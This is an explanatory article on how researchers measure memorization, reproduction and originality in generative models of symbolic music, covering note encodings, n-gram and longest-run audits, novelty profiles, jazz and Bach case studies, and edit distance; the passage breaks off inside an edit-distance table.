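# Measuring memorization and originality in generative models for symbolic music

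## Symbolic music, the models that write it, and what counts as a copy

Symbolic music is music represented as discrete notes, each with a pitch, a start time and a duration. MIDI files, printed scores and folk tunes typed out in letters are all symbolic, but sound recordings are not. Generative models for symbolic music train on a corpus of existing pieces and then write sequences of notes in a similar style. They sometimes reproduce several bars of a piece from the training corpus, so a musician who uses the output may publish someone else's tune without knowing it.

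Copying in music is hard to measure for two reasons. Composers share a great deal of material, so some overlap with older pieces is normal in any new one. Listeners also recognize a tune after many kinds of changes, such as when a singer starts it on a different note or sings it at half the speed.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that reproduction of training data can be measured, but that few developers of music systems measure it. One difficulty is defining what counts as a copy. In 2020 a user of Music Transformer, a model from Google's Magenta group, complained that it kept playing well-known classical melodies note for note, and asked for a check to block output with more than six or eight consecutive notes from the data. A Magenta developer replied that the team had tried hard to remove such output, and that one obstacle was "the lack of a clear definition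 for 'too similar'". *Measuring When a Music Generation Algorithm Copies Too Much* (Yin, Reuben and colleagues, 2022) reports this exchange and proposes a measure.

### How computers store notes

MIDI, the Musical Instrument Digital Interface, dates from 1983 and began as a way to connect synthesizers and software. A MIDI file is a list of timed messages. As Briot, Hadjeres and Pachet (2017) explain in *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation*, a "note on" message carries a channel number for the instrument, a note number from 0 to 127 for the pitch and a velocity from 0 to 127 for the loudness; a "note off" message ends the note. Time runs in ticks, so that in a file with 384 ticks to the quarter note a sixteenth note lasts 96. Note numbers count semitones, the distance between neighbouring piano keys. Middle C is 60 and the E above it is 64. Whyatt and Harrison (2026), in *Computational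 Features for Symbolic Melody Analysis*, give the conversion from a frequency of f hertz:

n = 69 + 12 · log₂(f / 440), rounded to the nearest whole number.

The A at 440 hertz is therefore 69, and each octave adds 12.

MIDI records what a player did but omits much of the written score. It gives A♯ and B♭ the same note number, drops repeat signs, and reduces parts, staves and voices to flat tracks. *Does Notation Matter?* (Poltronieri, Spanio and colleagues, 2026) compared MIDI with MusicXML, the usual exchange format for full scores. In its collection of about 13,000 scores, 61% contained at least one note whose spelling could not be recovered from the pitch alone. The lost spelling matters little for a study of copying, since a respelled note sounds the same, but the lost repeat signs can matter more, because software that writes a repeat out in full turns one passage into two identical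 ones.

ABC notation stores a tune as text. Letters give the pitch, upper and lower case separate the octaves, and numbers multiply a default note length. With the quarter note as default, the first phrase of Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" in C major reads:

EEFG | GFED | CCDE | E3/2 D/2 D2 |

Folk musicians designed their collections around ABC notation, which suits single melodies. The notation is less standardized for music in several parts. Poltronieri and colleagues point out that MuPT and NotaGen, two recent models that write ABC, extend it in incompatible ways.

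A piano roll is a grid with time steps along one side and pitches along the other, and each cell is marked if that pitch is sounding. Briot and colleagues explain that a long note and a repeated short note fill the same cells. The opening phrase of "Ode to Joy" has fifteen notes, including five pairs of repeated pitches, so an unmodified piano roll shows only ten. Designers solve this with an extra grid that marks where each note starts, or with a "hold" symbol for a note that continues.

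The fourth way to store notes is as a set of points rather than a sequence. In *Geometric Representations for Transformed Pattern Matching in Music*, Meredith (2026) represents each note as a point in a plane, with onset time as the first coordinate and pitch as the second. Moving a passage to another key shifts its points up or down, and playing it later shifts them to the right. Point sets handle polyphony, music in which several notes sound at once, as easily as a single line. Polyphony is harder to handle in a sequence. Yin and colleagues show half a bar of piano music in the token format of Music Transformer, where two notes that sound together are ten places apart, so a search for short matching runs would miss the connection between them.

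### How a model writes a piece

Most current systems process music the way language models process text, first converting each piece into tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Early systems used MIDI messages almost unchanged, with tokens for starting a note, ending a note and letting time pass. A later scheme, REMI, gives every note a duration and adds markers for bars and beats, as *SymPAC* (2024) describes. MuPT and NotaGen instead treat ABC notation as plain text. Because the same passage can look quite different from one system to the next, an auditor has to convert the output back into notes to compare two systems.

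The model then learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole piece is a product of such predictions:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns higher probability to the pieces in the corpus. To write something new, a program uses the model to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it, and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Random sampling picks a token in proportion to its probability, so the same opening can lead to different continuations.

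The choice between random sampling and greedy decoding affects how often a model produces a copy. Suppose a corpus contains a fifteen-note phrase many times, and each note is one token. If the model gives each correct next note a probability of 0.9 after the first note, random sampling produces the whole phrase with probability 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%. At a probability of 0.6 per note, it produces the phrase less than once in a thousand attempts. Greedy decoding produces it every time in both cases.

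These models have grown large. *ARIMA* (2026) reports that Aria, a model of piano music, has 631 million parameters and was trained on about 60,000 hours of MIDI transcribed from piano recordings. Audio generators can also use symbolic prediction. *YuE2* (2026) describes a system of about 3.6 billion parameters that can write a symbolic score as a plan before it produces sound. Other designs do not predict one token at a time, such as networks that generate a piano roll as if it were an image. An auditor who works only from the output can test all of these models in the same way.

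Because music repeats, a model that has access to enough of the piece it is writing can also copy from that piece. In *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, Fathi (2026) trained small Transformers, networks that weigh earlier tokens when predicting the next, on folk tunes with between 6 and 336 tokens of visible history. The longest history cut the prediction error on unseen tunes by 71%. A simple copying rule accounted for 94% of that improvement, and the benefit disappeared when Fathi overwrote the earlier occurrence of a repeated passage. This kind of copying draws on the piece in progress and needs no memory of any training piece, so a model may also reproduce a passage from a user's prompt that was never in its training corpus.

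### Memorization, reproduction, plagiarism and infringement

Discussions of copying often conflate four claims. Memorization means that a model's parameters keep information about a particular training piece, whether or not that information ever appears in the output. Reproduction means that the output contains a recognizable passage from a training piece. Plagiarism is taking another's material without acknowledgment, and musicians judge it by their own norms. Infringement is copying of protected expression that a court would hold unlawful.

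In *The Files are in the Computer*, the legal scholars Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) separate the first two claims by when each event happens. Memorization happens during training. What they call regurgitation happens when someone runs the model and it outputs an exact or near copy of training data. They call this extraction if the person set out to get the copy. (They reserve "memorization" for near-exact copies of a substantial portion of a work, which is narrower than the sense above.) A model can memorize a piece that no user ever hears. For instance, its operator may install a filter that blocks any output too close to the corpus, but the piece is still in the parameters and would return if the operator removed the filter.

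Reproduction without plagiarism is common in human music. In 1909 a Paris music journal asked composers for pieces on a five-note theme that spells HAYDN. Ravel, Debussy and four others wrote them, and nobody was deceived by the shared theme. A musician who asks a model for variations on the "Ode to Joy" and credits Beethoven isn't plagiarizing either. Some material is also too ordinary for anyone to own. Yin and colleagues found that Music Transformer, stopped at the usual point in its training, often wrote long runs of one repeated note. Classical string quartets contain such runs too, so it would be odd to call it theft when one generated passage came close to four bars of Mozart.

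A student who hands in the "Ode to Joy" as an original melody plagiarizes Beethoven but does not infringe copyright. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) lists what infringement requires in United States law: a protected work, copying of its protected elements, and no exception such as fair use. The student's copy does not meet the first requirement because Beethoven's music has long been in the public domain.

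Infringement does not imply that the other three claims are all true. A person who copies a protected song and credits its composer has not plagiarized but may still infringe. Haviv and colleagues stress that infringement does not require memorization either. The protected tune might have come from the user's prompt.

Cooper and Grimmelmann disagree with Haviv and colleagues about the first claim. They hold that a model that has memorized a work contains a reproduction of it, though they leave open whether that reproduction infringes. Haviv and colleagues answer that researchers infer memorization from attacks on the model, and that these attacks bring in prior knowledge, for example when the prompt is a passage from the book under test. In their view, successful extraction proves that the model holds some information, but not that it holds a copy in the legal sense. *Probabilistic "Copies"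 in Generative AI Models* (2026) replies that a result that depends on the prompt shows only that the information is not uniformly easy to extract, and that a properly validated test rules out the prompt as the source. This reply seems right on the technical point. If a model continues a tune correctly for forty notes after a prompt of five, the prompt cannot have supplied the forty, unless the continuation is so conventional that any competent musician would have written it. That exception comes up constantly in music. Whether a set of parameters counts as a "copy" in law is a separate question, and courts have begun to rule on it.

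An audit of a model's outputs most directly tests for reproduction. A long, distinctive match with a training piece is also good evidence of memorization. Finding no matches is weaker evidence against memorization, because the audit may not have included a prompt that would elicit a memorized piece. To identify plagiarism, Yin and colleagues look for both perceivable similarity and circumstantial evidence that the later composer knew the earlier piece. For a model, the training corpus can provide that circumstantial evidence if the developer discloses its contents.

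### What each encoding treats as a match

Ravel's minuet on HAYDN shows how unclear the idea of a match can be. The theme is B–A–D–D–G, and Meredith starts from a list of 28 occurrences found by an earlier analyst, Soucy. None matches the printed theme in both pitch and rhythm, so under a strict definition of a match, the theme never occurs. Half of the 28 are melodies, some backwards and one both backwards and upside down. The other half play the notes together as a chord, and Ravel used the same kinds of chord in works unrelated to Haydn. Meredith adds three more occurrences, one of which other writers had apparently missed because its notes cross between voices in the score.

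Software needs a rule for deciding what counts as a copy, and most of that rule lies in the encoding, the features of each note that are compared. Two short phrases show the effect. Phrase A is the opening of the "Ode to Joy", which has fifteen notes: twelve quarter notes, then a dotted quarter, an eighth and a half note. Phrase B is A moved up two semitones, with the same rhythm and one wrong note. The note in eighth position, a quarter note, should be MIDI pitch 64 but is 67.

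| Encoding | Phrase A | Phrase B | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pitch (MIDI number) | 64 64 65 67 67 65 64 62 60 60 62 64 64 62 62 | 66 66 67 69 69 67 66 67 62 62 64 66 66 64 64 | 15 of 15 |
| Interval (semitones from the previous note) | 0 +1 +2 0 −2 −1 −2 −2 0 +2 +2 0 −2 0 | 0 +1 +2 0 −2 −1 +1 −5 0 +2 +2 0 −2 0 | 2 of 14 |
| Contour (S same, U up, D down) | S U U S D D D D S U U S D S | S U U S D D U D S U U S D S | 1 of 14 |
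| Scale degree (A in C major, B in D major) | 3 3 4 5 5 4 3 2 1 1 2 3 3 2 2 | 3 3 4 5 5 4 3 4 1 1 2 3 3 2 2 | 1 of 15 |
| Duration ratio (each note to the one before) | 1 (eleven times), 3/2, 1/3, 4 | 1 (eleven times), 3/2, 1/3, 4 | 0 of 14 |

Anyone who knows the tune would probably recognize B as the "Ode to Joy" with a mistake in it, but comparing absolute pitches gives no matches at any position.

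Intervals discard the starting note and keep everything else about pitch. One wrong note changes two intervals, the ones before and after it. Intervals also differ between a major tune and its minor version, where some steps shrink by a semitone. Contour keeps only the direction of each step (up, down or level), so it tolerates small changes but also matches unrelated tunes. Five successive steps can form only 3⁵ = 243 contours, so a corpus of a thousand tunes must repeat some of them many times.

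Scale degree counts each note from the keynote, usually without regard to octave. A wrong note changes one position in the sequence, rather than the two it would change in a sequence of intervals. But the key has to be determined first, and files often omit it or give it incorrectly. The standard method, as Whyatt and Harrison describe it, tallies the pitches of the melody and picks whichever of the 24 major and minor keys correlates best with the tally. If it picks the wrong key, every degree in the phrase shifts. A related encoding counts steps on the staff and ignores sharps and flats, so major and minor versions of a theme match. Meredith finds that three of the backward statements of the theme in Ravel's minuet are exact transpositions of one another when counted in semitones, and five are when counted in staff steps.

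Duration ratios ignore both pitch and tempo. On their own they do little to distinguish this melody, since any tune that begins with twelve equal notes has the same first eleven ratios as the "Ode to Joy". They become useful when combined with a pitch encoding.

Most audits should ignore transposition, the movement of every note by the same interval, partly because of how people hear melodies. *Melody transposition tolerance in the human cortex* points out that people start "Happy Birthday" on different notes and remember the song by how its pitches relate to each other. *Intervals as musical fingerprints*, a review of experiments on melody, reports that listeners rely on contour when a tune they have just heard returns in a new key, but recognise familiar folk tunes best when both contour and interval sizes are preserved. This favours comparing intervals rather than contour alone for well-known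 melodies, which people are most likely to accuse a model of copying.

The other reason is that developers routinely enlarge a small training corpus by transposing it. Yin and colleagues transposed their string quartets by anything from five semitones down to six up before training Music Transformer, and Fathi used the same range for folk tunes. This gives twelve versions of every passage, including the original. An auditor who compared absolute pitches with the original files would miss a perfect copy of any of the eleven transposed versions. The developers of folk-rnn, a model of folk tunes, instead transposed the whole corpus to a keynote of C, so its copies are in C whatever the key of the source.

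Tempo needs similar treatment. Whyatt and Harrison write the opening rhythm of "Happy Birthday" as 0.75, 0.25, 1, 1, 1 beats. Singing it twice as fast halves all five numbers but leaves the ratios between successive notes, 1/3, 4, 1, 1, unchanged. Notation raises the same difficulty, since one editor may write in quarter notes what another writes in eighths. *SSIMuse* (2025) lists detecting time-scaled copies among the goals of a similarity measure. In recorded performances, pianists stretch individual notes, so exact ratios rarely survive and comparisons need some tolerance.

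The key is worth keeping in one case, when the question is whether a model has stored a particular file. Agreement in absolute pitch is then extra evidence, provided the developer did not transpose the corpus.

### The form of an audit

Yin and colleagues set out a procedure that most later audits share in outline. The auditor cuts the model's output into excerpts, the queries Q, and the training corpus into excerpts, the targets R. A similarity function c takes a query and a target and returns a number from 0 to 1. It gives 1 when an excerpt meets itself, and the order of the two excerpts makes no difference. The originality score of a query q is

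OS(q, R) = 1 − max c(q, r), with the maximum over every r in R.

An exact copy of any training excerpt scores 0. The formula uses the maximum similarity because a passage copied from one piece is a copy even if it barely resembles the others, and an average over thousands of targets would hide it. Adding targets can therefore lower an originality score but never raise it, so scores are not directly comparable across corpora of different sizes. They are also not directly comparable across excerpts of different lengths.

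An originality score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a baseline showing what human music scores. Yin and colleagues took 71 string quartet movements by Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven, set seven aside, drew fifty excerpts of sixteen beats from those seven and scored them against the other 64. They held out whole movements because a movement repeats its own themes, so an excerpt could otherwise match a later passage of the same movement. The scores form a distribution for composers working in one style, with a mean and a 95% confidence interval around it. If a model's mean score falls below the interval, the model borrows more from the corpus than the composers did from one another.

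Held-out pieces have to be different from the training pieces, but folk tunes circulate under several titles. Before dividing his collections into training and test sets, Fathi therefore grouped any two tunes that shared at least half of the smaller tune's sixteen-token patterns. In O'Neill's 1903 collection of Irish music, this rule merged 166 groups. If matching tunes had been split between the two sets, the held-out tunes would have looked unoriginal, which would have lowered the baseline and made a model that copied seem normal.

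Audits differ most in how they decide whether a match counts as a copy. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) compares a generated melody with its nearest and second-nearest training melodies, on the reasoning that a copy should be very close to one piece and clearly further from the next. This helps avoid flagging commonplace material, which tends to be close to many pieces, but it could miss a copy of a tune that appears twice in the corpus. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), an audit of audio models, searches the training set by machine and has listeners judge the closest matches.

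A high originality score does not mean the music is good, since a program that picked pitches at random would score very well. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, split originality into freedom from plagiarism, diversity of output and creativity. The procedure above addresses only the first, through the narrower question of reproduction. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) measures the longest series of notes and chords that a generated piece shares, in order, with a training piece, flags similarity above 0.8, and compares the results with those for held-out music. It is unusually explicit that these figures concern overlap with a corpus and do not bear on plagiarism, authorship or intent.

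## Counting shared note sequences

The simplest way to compare a generated piece with a training corpus is to look for exact matches. A program slides a window of n notes along the piece, one note at a time, and checks whether the contents of each window occur anywhere in the corpus. The contents of a window are an n-gram, a run of n consecutive symbols. The symbols can be pitches, intervals, or notes complete with their durations. A piece of N notes has N − n + 1 windows, and two numbers summarize the search:

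S(n) = (number of windows whose contents occur in the corpus) / (N − n + 1)

L = the largest n for which S(n) is above zero

S(n) is the share of the piece's n-grams that occur in the corpus, and L is the length of the longest run that is identical in the piece and the corpus. Every long match contains shorter ones, so S(n) never rises as n grows, and it is zero when n exceeds L.

The altered "Ode to Joy" from the previous section can serve as a small test, with phrase A as the whole training corpus and phrase B as a model's output. A is the original opening, and B is the same fifteen notes two semitones higher, with one wrong note in eighth position. In absolute pitch, none of B's twelve four-note patterns occurs in A, so this count does not detect the copying. B also has eleven patterns of four successive intervals, each covering five notes. Six of these occur in A, and the other five all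 include the wrong note. The longest shared runs are seven notes each, one on each side of the wrong note.

The result depends heavily on the length of the pattern. These are the counts for B when the program compares intervals:

| Pattern length in notes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in B | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Patterns that occur in A | 13 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
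| Share | 93% | 77% | 67% | 55% | 40% | 22% | 0% |

An auditor using four-note patterns would report that two thirds of B comes from A, but would find no overlap with eight-note patterns. The two phrases have the same rhythm, so also requiring durations to match would not change any of these figures.

### Searching a large corpus

Comparing every window with every position in the corpus is slow. *Music transcription modelling and composition using deep learning* (Sturm, Santos and colleagues, 2016) describes the folk-rnn corpus, which has 23,636 folk tunes and about 2.8 million pitch symbols. A new tune of 100 notes has 97 four-note windows, so a direct search would need about 270 million comparisons.

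An index avoids most of this work. The program reads the corpus once and enters every n-gram in a hash table, which can find an entry without searching through the others. Each entry lists the pieces and positions where that n-gram occurs. Checking the new tune then takes 97 lookups. If the index stores intervals, one entry covers a pattern in all twelve keys.

A hash table needs a fixed n, but the length of the longest run isn't known in advance. A program can search for it with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the notes that follow it, as a dictionary sorts words by their letters. This puts passages that begin alike next to each other. A search that halves the list at each step can then find the longest match for any starting note in about 22 steps among 2.8 million positions. In both kinds of index, the program has to put a marker between pieces to avoid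 false matches that run from the end of one tune into the start of the next.

### Novelty profiles

No single pattern length is right, so one solution is to report results for many lengths. Colombo, Brea and Gerstner (2018) did this in *Learning to Generate Music with BachProp* for BachProp, a neural network that generates scores in the style of its training corpus. A common check for memorization compares a model's prediction error on training pieces with its error on held-out pieces. Colombo and colleagues considered this too coarse because it works on whole songs and can't pick out short passages.

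BachProp represents each note by its pitch, its duration and the time since the previous note began. A pattern of n notes is new unless the reference corpus contains a sequence that matches it in all three features. The novelty score of a piece is the fraction of its n-note patterns that are new, which equals 1 − S(n). The novelty profile plots this score against n.

To find out what novelty score a model should have, Colombo and colleagues calculated the auto-novelty of the corpus by scoring each human piece against all the others. The resulting distribution describes how much the pieces of one style share, and in their view an ideal model would match it. A model with lower novelty copies too much, and one with much higher novelty has probably missed the style.

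BachProp and six other models were tested on a corpus of 357 Bach chorales, which are short hymn settings in four parts. Each model generated as many pieces as the corpus contains.

| Model | Design | Novelty compared with Bach's auto-novelty |
|---|---|---|
| BachProp | Predicts the time shift, then the duration, then the pitch | Median close to Bach's and above it |
| PolyDAC | Uses a separate network for each of the three features | Median close to Bach's and above it |
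| DeepBach | Earlier published system for chorales | Median close to Bach's and above it, with very little variation |
| PolyRNN | Magenta's system for music in several parts | Very little variation |
| IndepBP | Predicts the three features independently | Within the target range, but lower for long patterns |
| MidiBP | Predicts a stream of MIDI-like events | Within the target range, but lower for long patterns |
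| MLP | Bases each prediction on the five latest notes | Clearly outside the target range |

IndepBP and MidiBP are the two models suspected of copying. Their novelty fell below Bach's only as the patterns grew longer, so a test at one short pattern length would not have shown the problem. Colombo and colleagues conclude that these models were closer to reproducing or recombining old patterns than to learning how notes depend on one another. The prediction results fit this reading for IndepBP, which borrowed more from the chorales than BachProp did but predicted the correct pitch less often (63% of the time, against 77%).

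DeepBach and PolyRNN also differ from Bach in how little the novelty of their output varies, which an average would not show. Some of Bach's chorales share a lot with the rest of the corpus and others share little, whereas these two models' pieces were about equally novel.

Colombo and colleagues also calculated the auto-novelty of each model's output by comparing each generated piece with the model's other pieces. Low scores mean that the pieces closely resemble one another, which can happen even if none of them copy Bach. BachProp and PolyDAC scored closest to the human corpus.

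The definition could favour the models because it compares pitches, not intervals. Colombo and colleagues transposed every training piece at random before each pass through the data, by up to 20 different amounts. Checking the output against a reference corpus in the original keys alone would therefore miss many of the model's copies. This would affect Bach's chorales less, because he used some keys much more than others and his pieces would often match in the same key. A model that copied as much as Bach but spread its output over more keys would appear more original than he was.

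A second weakness is that BachProp merges the four parts into one sequence, in which the notes of a chord follow one another with a time shift of zero. Six consecutive notes may therefore cover only a chord and a half, and changing one note in an inner part breaks every pattern that includes it.

### The longest identical run

Hadjeres and Pachet (2016) used the other count in *DeepBach*. They started with 352 Bach chorales, added every transposition that fitted the singers' ranges to get 2,503 pieces, and trained the model on 80% of these. Adding transpositions to the reference corpus is an alternative to comparing intervals, because a search for exact pitches can then find copies in other keys.

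One evaluation of DeepBach measured the longest passage, in beats, that each chorale shares with the training set. It covered fifty held-out chorales by Bach, fifty that DeepBach wrote freely, and fifty in which DeepBach wrote three lower parts under a melody from one of the held-out chorales. When each voice was searched separately, the model's longest matches clustered around five or six beats. When all four voices had to match together, the longest matches were around two beats, which is little more than a move from one chord to the next.

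Bach's own chorales had longer matches with the training set, on average, than DeepBach's did. Hadjeres and Pachet describe this "self-plagiarism" as part of the style, which repeats many cadences and typical melodic movements exactly. They conclude that DeepBach isn't prone to plagiarism.

The comparison with Bach is more convincing for the alto, tenor and bass, which he composed himself, than for the soprano, which sings a hymn tune he usually took from elsewhere. Bach harmonized some tunes several times, so a held-out chorale can share an entire melody with a training chorale. These cases produced the most extreme values for the soprano, and a model could copy long stretches of melody and still fall within the range of Bach's own chorales. The two-beat result for all voices together is weaker evidence of originality, since a copy with one altered alto note in every bar would also produce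 only short matches.

Hadjeres and Pachet published histograms, so a single long copy would stand out at the far end even if it hardly changed the average. But fifty pieces are too few to detect rare copying. If a model copied a long passage in one chorale out of twenty, a sample of fifty would still contain no such passage about 8% of the time.

The longest run also depends on how much music there is to match. *Song From PI* (2016) reports the longest sequence of pitches that each output of its neural network for pop music shares with the training data. The average was 3.46 seconds with one hour of training data and 4.65 seconds with 100 hours, an increase the paper attributes to the greater number of possible matches. It calls the matches very small and concludes that the model can write new music. But at the system's tempo of 120 beats per minute, 4.65 seconds is more than two bars of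 four beats, enough to recognize many pop songs. It is hard to say whether this amount is normal without the same measurement for human songs.

### Checking one tune by hand

Sturm and colleagues looked more closely at one generated tune, "The Mal's Copporim." Besides folk-rnn, they trained a second network that writes ABC notation one character at a time and generates titles as well as music. It produced 72,376 tunes, many of which they shared with the website where folk musicians had collected the training tunes. One user picked out "The Mal's Copporim" and enjoyed playing its opening on the harp.

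Sturm and colleagues asked whether the network had simply reproduced parts of its training data, and searched for the most characteristic elements of the tune. This is what they found:

| Element of "The Mal's Copporim" | Occurrences in the training tunes |
|---|---|
| Rising scale in the second half of bar 12 | 13 times, in nine tunes |
| Bar 9, a falling line that alternates with a low A | In one tune, "Underwood", in another key |
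| Bar 2 | Once, in a version of "Durham Rangers" |
| Bars 3 and 4 | None |
| Final bar | None |

They also checked what surrounds these matches. The scale leads up to a high A in the generated tune, but it does so in only three of the training tunes that contain the scale. Bar 9 has a different harmony in "Underwood", and the next bar is quite different.

An automatic count would record 13 matches for the scale and one for bar 9. A musician would give bar 9 more weight, because the scale is common material that appears in nine tunes, and a distinctive bar that occurs in only one tune might have come from that tune. Even so, one bar in a different harmonic setting is weak evidence of copying. The evidence would be much stronger if the following bars also matched.

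This method is too slow for 72,376 tunes, and the researchers applied it to one that a listener had chosen because it was appealing. They also decided which elements were characteristic and looked for exact matches, so they could have missed a close variant of bar 3. The check is good evidence that this tune isn't a wholesale copy, but it can't show how often the network copies.

### Jazz solos

Jazz players learn and reuse stock phrases, so some overlap between solos is normal. Haviv Hakimi, Bhonker and El-Yaniv (2020), in *BebopNet*, trained a model on 284 transcribed solos by eight saxophonists, including Charlie Parker, Stan Getz and Sonny Stitt. They treated two sequences as identical if one is a transposition of the other. For each solo they calculated the percentage of its n-grams that occur in any other solo, and they did the same for the human players as a baseline. They also measured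 the longest sequence each solo shares with each player's solos.

Haviv Hakimi and colleagues report an average "plagiarism level" of 3.8 for BebopNet. This falls within the human range, so they say the model can be accused of plagiarism as much as some of the jazz giants can.

The supplement to *BebopNet* has the averages for every pair of players, and they are more favourable to the model than that remark suggests. This selection gives the average longest run that solos by the player on the left share with solos by the player at the top:

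| | Adderley | Gordon | Getz | Parker | Stitt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getz | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Parker | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Stitt | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| BebopNet | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Stitt repeated himself most, with an average shared run of 10.3 notes between one of his solos and his others. The averages between different players range from 3.3 to 7.2 across the full set. BebopNet's averages range from 2.7 to 3.9, and for each of the eight saxophonists, its average is lower than any human player's. By this measure, the model's solos had less in common with the players' solos than the players' solos had with one another.

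The reported figure of 3.8 is harder to interpret. The paper describes it as a comparison with the entire corpus, but the supplement lists 3.8 for the model's solos compared with each other. The average longest match in the whole corpus also can't be shorter than the average longest match in Dexter Gordon's solos alone, which is 3.9. The paper gives no unit for the 3.8, so that figure may measure something else.

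The number of solos by each player also affects the averages. The corpus contains far more solos by Gordon and Getz than by Cannonball Adderley, and nearly everyone's matches with Adderley are shorter. *Song From PI* found the same effect with larger amounts of pop music.

### Short patterns and commonplace material

At short lengths, nearly all music in a style overlaps. Four notes of a rising major scale occur in a huge number of tunes, so finding them in a model's output doesn't show where they came from. *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation* (2026) treats overlap at this length as desirable. It counts the generated patterns of two and three notes that occur in the source, to check that the output keeps to the source's local style. It also measures the share of the source's four-note patterns that appear in the output. For jazz solos this share reached 92%,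 with notes identified by name, ignoring octave, so a test that treated four-note matches as evidence of copying would have counted almost all of the source's patterns as copied.

Some older methods guarantee that short sequences in their output also appear in the training data. A Markov model chooses each note based on the few notes before it, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (Ji, Luo and Yang, 2020) points out that such models can only produce subsequences that exist in their data. *Maximum entropy models capture melodic styles* (2016) reports that the longest run shared with the data grows very fast as the model takes more preceding notes into account.

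Long matches can be commonplace too. When notes are encoded as intervals, a run of twenty repeated notes becomes nineteen zeros and matches every other such run, whatever the pitch. An auditor can reduce this problem by using an index to count how many different training pieces contain each pattern and ignoring the patterns that occur in many. The cutoff needs care because a famous tune may appear in the corpus many times, and the rule would then discard the passages that a model is most likely to have memorized.

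A piece's own repeats also distort the count. Many folk tunes repeat each half. If a bar that matches the corpus occurs four times in a tune, S(n) counts it four times. The effect can be large in long outputs. *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation* reports a sequence of 16,384 notes, generated from a Telemann fantasia, in which one eight-note pattern occurred 182 times. A penalty on repetition reduced the highest count to 34. Counting each distinct pattern once gives a better estimate of how much different material a piece shares with the corpus.

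### Long patterns and altered copies

Searching for long patterns avoids most commonplace material but can miss copies with small changes. When a program compares intervals, one changed note in the middle of a passage breaks all n of the n-note patterns that contain it. Someone who changed one note in every eight of a stolen melody would leave no run longer than seven notes, so a search for eight-note patterns would find nothing, however long the melody was. A model that samples its notes at random can make such changes by chance, since it will sometimes choose a less likely note in the middle of a memorized passage and then return to the original.

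Exact matching is even less reliable when it includes rhythm. BachProp's definition counts a pattern as new if a single duration differs, so a dotted version of a plain melody would count as entirely original. Colombo and colleagues reduce the effect of uneven timing in live recordings by rounding every duration to a fixed set of note lengths before searching for matches.

These problems also affect filters. The Music Transformer user who asked Magenta to block copied output suggested a limit of six or eight consecutive notes. If the filter compared intervals, a limit of six would catch the altered "Ode to Joy", whose longest shared run is seven notes, but a limit of eight would miss it. Neither limit would suit jazz, because both would block a typical solo by Stitt, which shares a run of about ten notes with his other solos.

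### What averages hide

S(n) is an average over a whole piece, so it can't distinguish one long copied passage from many short coincidental matches. Suppose a generated piece of 200 notes copies a passage of 30 notes and shares nothing else with the corpus. It has 193 eight-note patterns, and 23 of them fall inside the copied passage, so S(8) is 12%. Another piece could get the same score from 23 short matches with 23 different tunes. The longest run, L, separates the two, since it is 30 notes for the first piece and about eight for the second. But L measures only the longest passage, so a piece that copied 30 notes from each of five tunes would have the same L as a piece that copied 30 notes from one.

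Averaging over many pieces hides even more copying. If one of the 357 chorales in a BachProp-style test were a complete copy, it would lower the mean novelty by at most 0.003 and barely move the median. The jazz figures have the same problem. If 99 generated solos shared runs of 3.3 notes with the human players and one solo copied 100 notes in a row from Parker, the mean would rise only to about 4.3, still within the range of the eight players' own averages (4.2 to 6.1).

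A better report covers the generated songs closest to the training data. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* reports the proportion of generated songs that its nearest-melody comparison classifies as memorized. *PopMelodyGen* (2026) takes a similar approach with interval n-grams. It compared 12,960 generated pop melodies with the licensed songs in its training data, and found a mean similarity to the nearest song of 0.061 and a maximum of 0.336. A score of about a third could come from scattered stock phrases or from a melody that copies a third of its notes. The developers therefore inspected the highest-scoring pairs by hand and found no obvious near-duplicates, though they warn that this is not a legal guarantee. Because they inspected only those pairs, they might have missed a copy whose frequent small changes lowered its score.

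## Finding altered copies of a melody

Exact searches miss copies with small changes, so auditors also use similarity measures that allow for such changes. Most of these measures line up two melodies, add up the changes needed to turn one into the other, and convert the total into a similarity score. They differ in which changes they allow and how much each one adds to the total.

### Edit distance

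The edit distance between two melodies is the smallest number of single-note changes that turns one into the other. A change can delete a note, insert a note or substitute one note for another. Spell checkers do the same calculation with letters.

There are too many possible series of changes to try them all, so a program fills in a table instead. The cell d(i, j) holds the distance between the first i notes of the original and the first j notes of the copy. The edges are easy to fill in, because turning i notes into nothing takes i deletions and building j notes from nothing takes j insertions. Every other cell depends on its neighbours:

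d(i, j) = d(i−1, j−1) if the two notes are the same

d(i, j) = 1 + min[ d(i−1, j), d(i, j−1), d(i−1, j−1) ] if they differ

The three options in the second line stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. As an example, the "Ode to Joy" contains the descent G–F–E–D–C. Suppose a copy adds an A after the G and leaves out the D:

| | (start) | G | A | F | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
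| **(start)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **G** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **F** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **E** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **D** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **C** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

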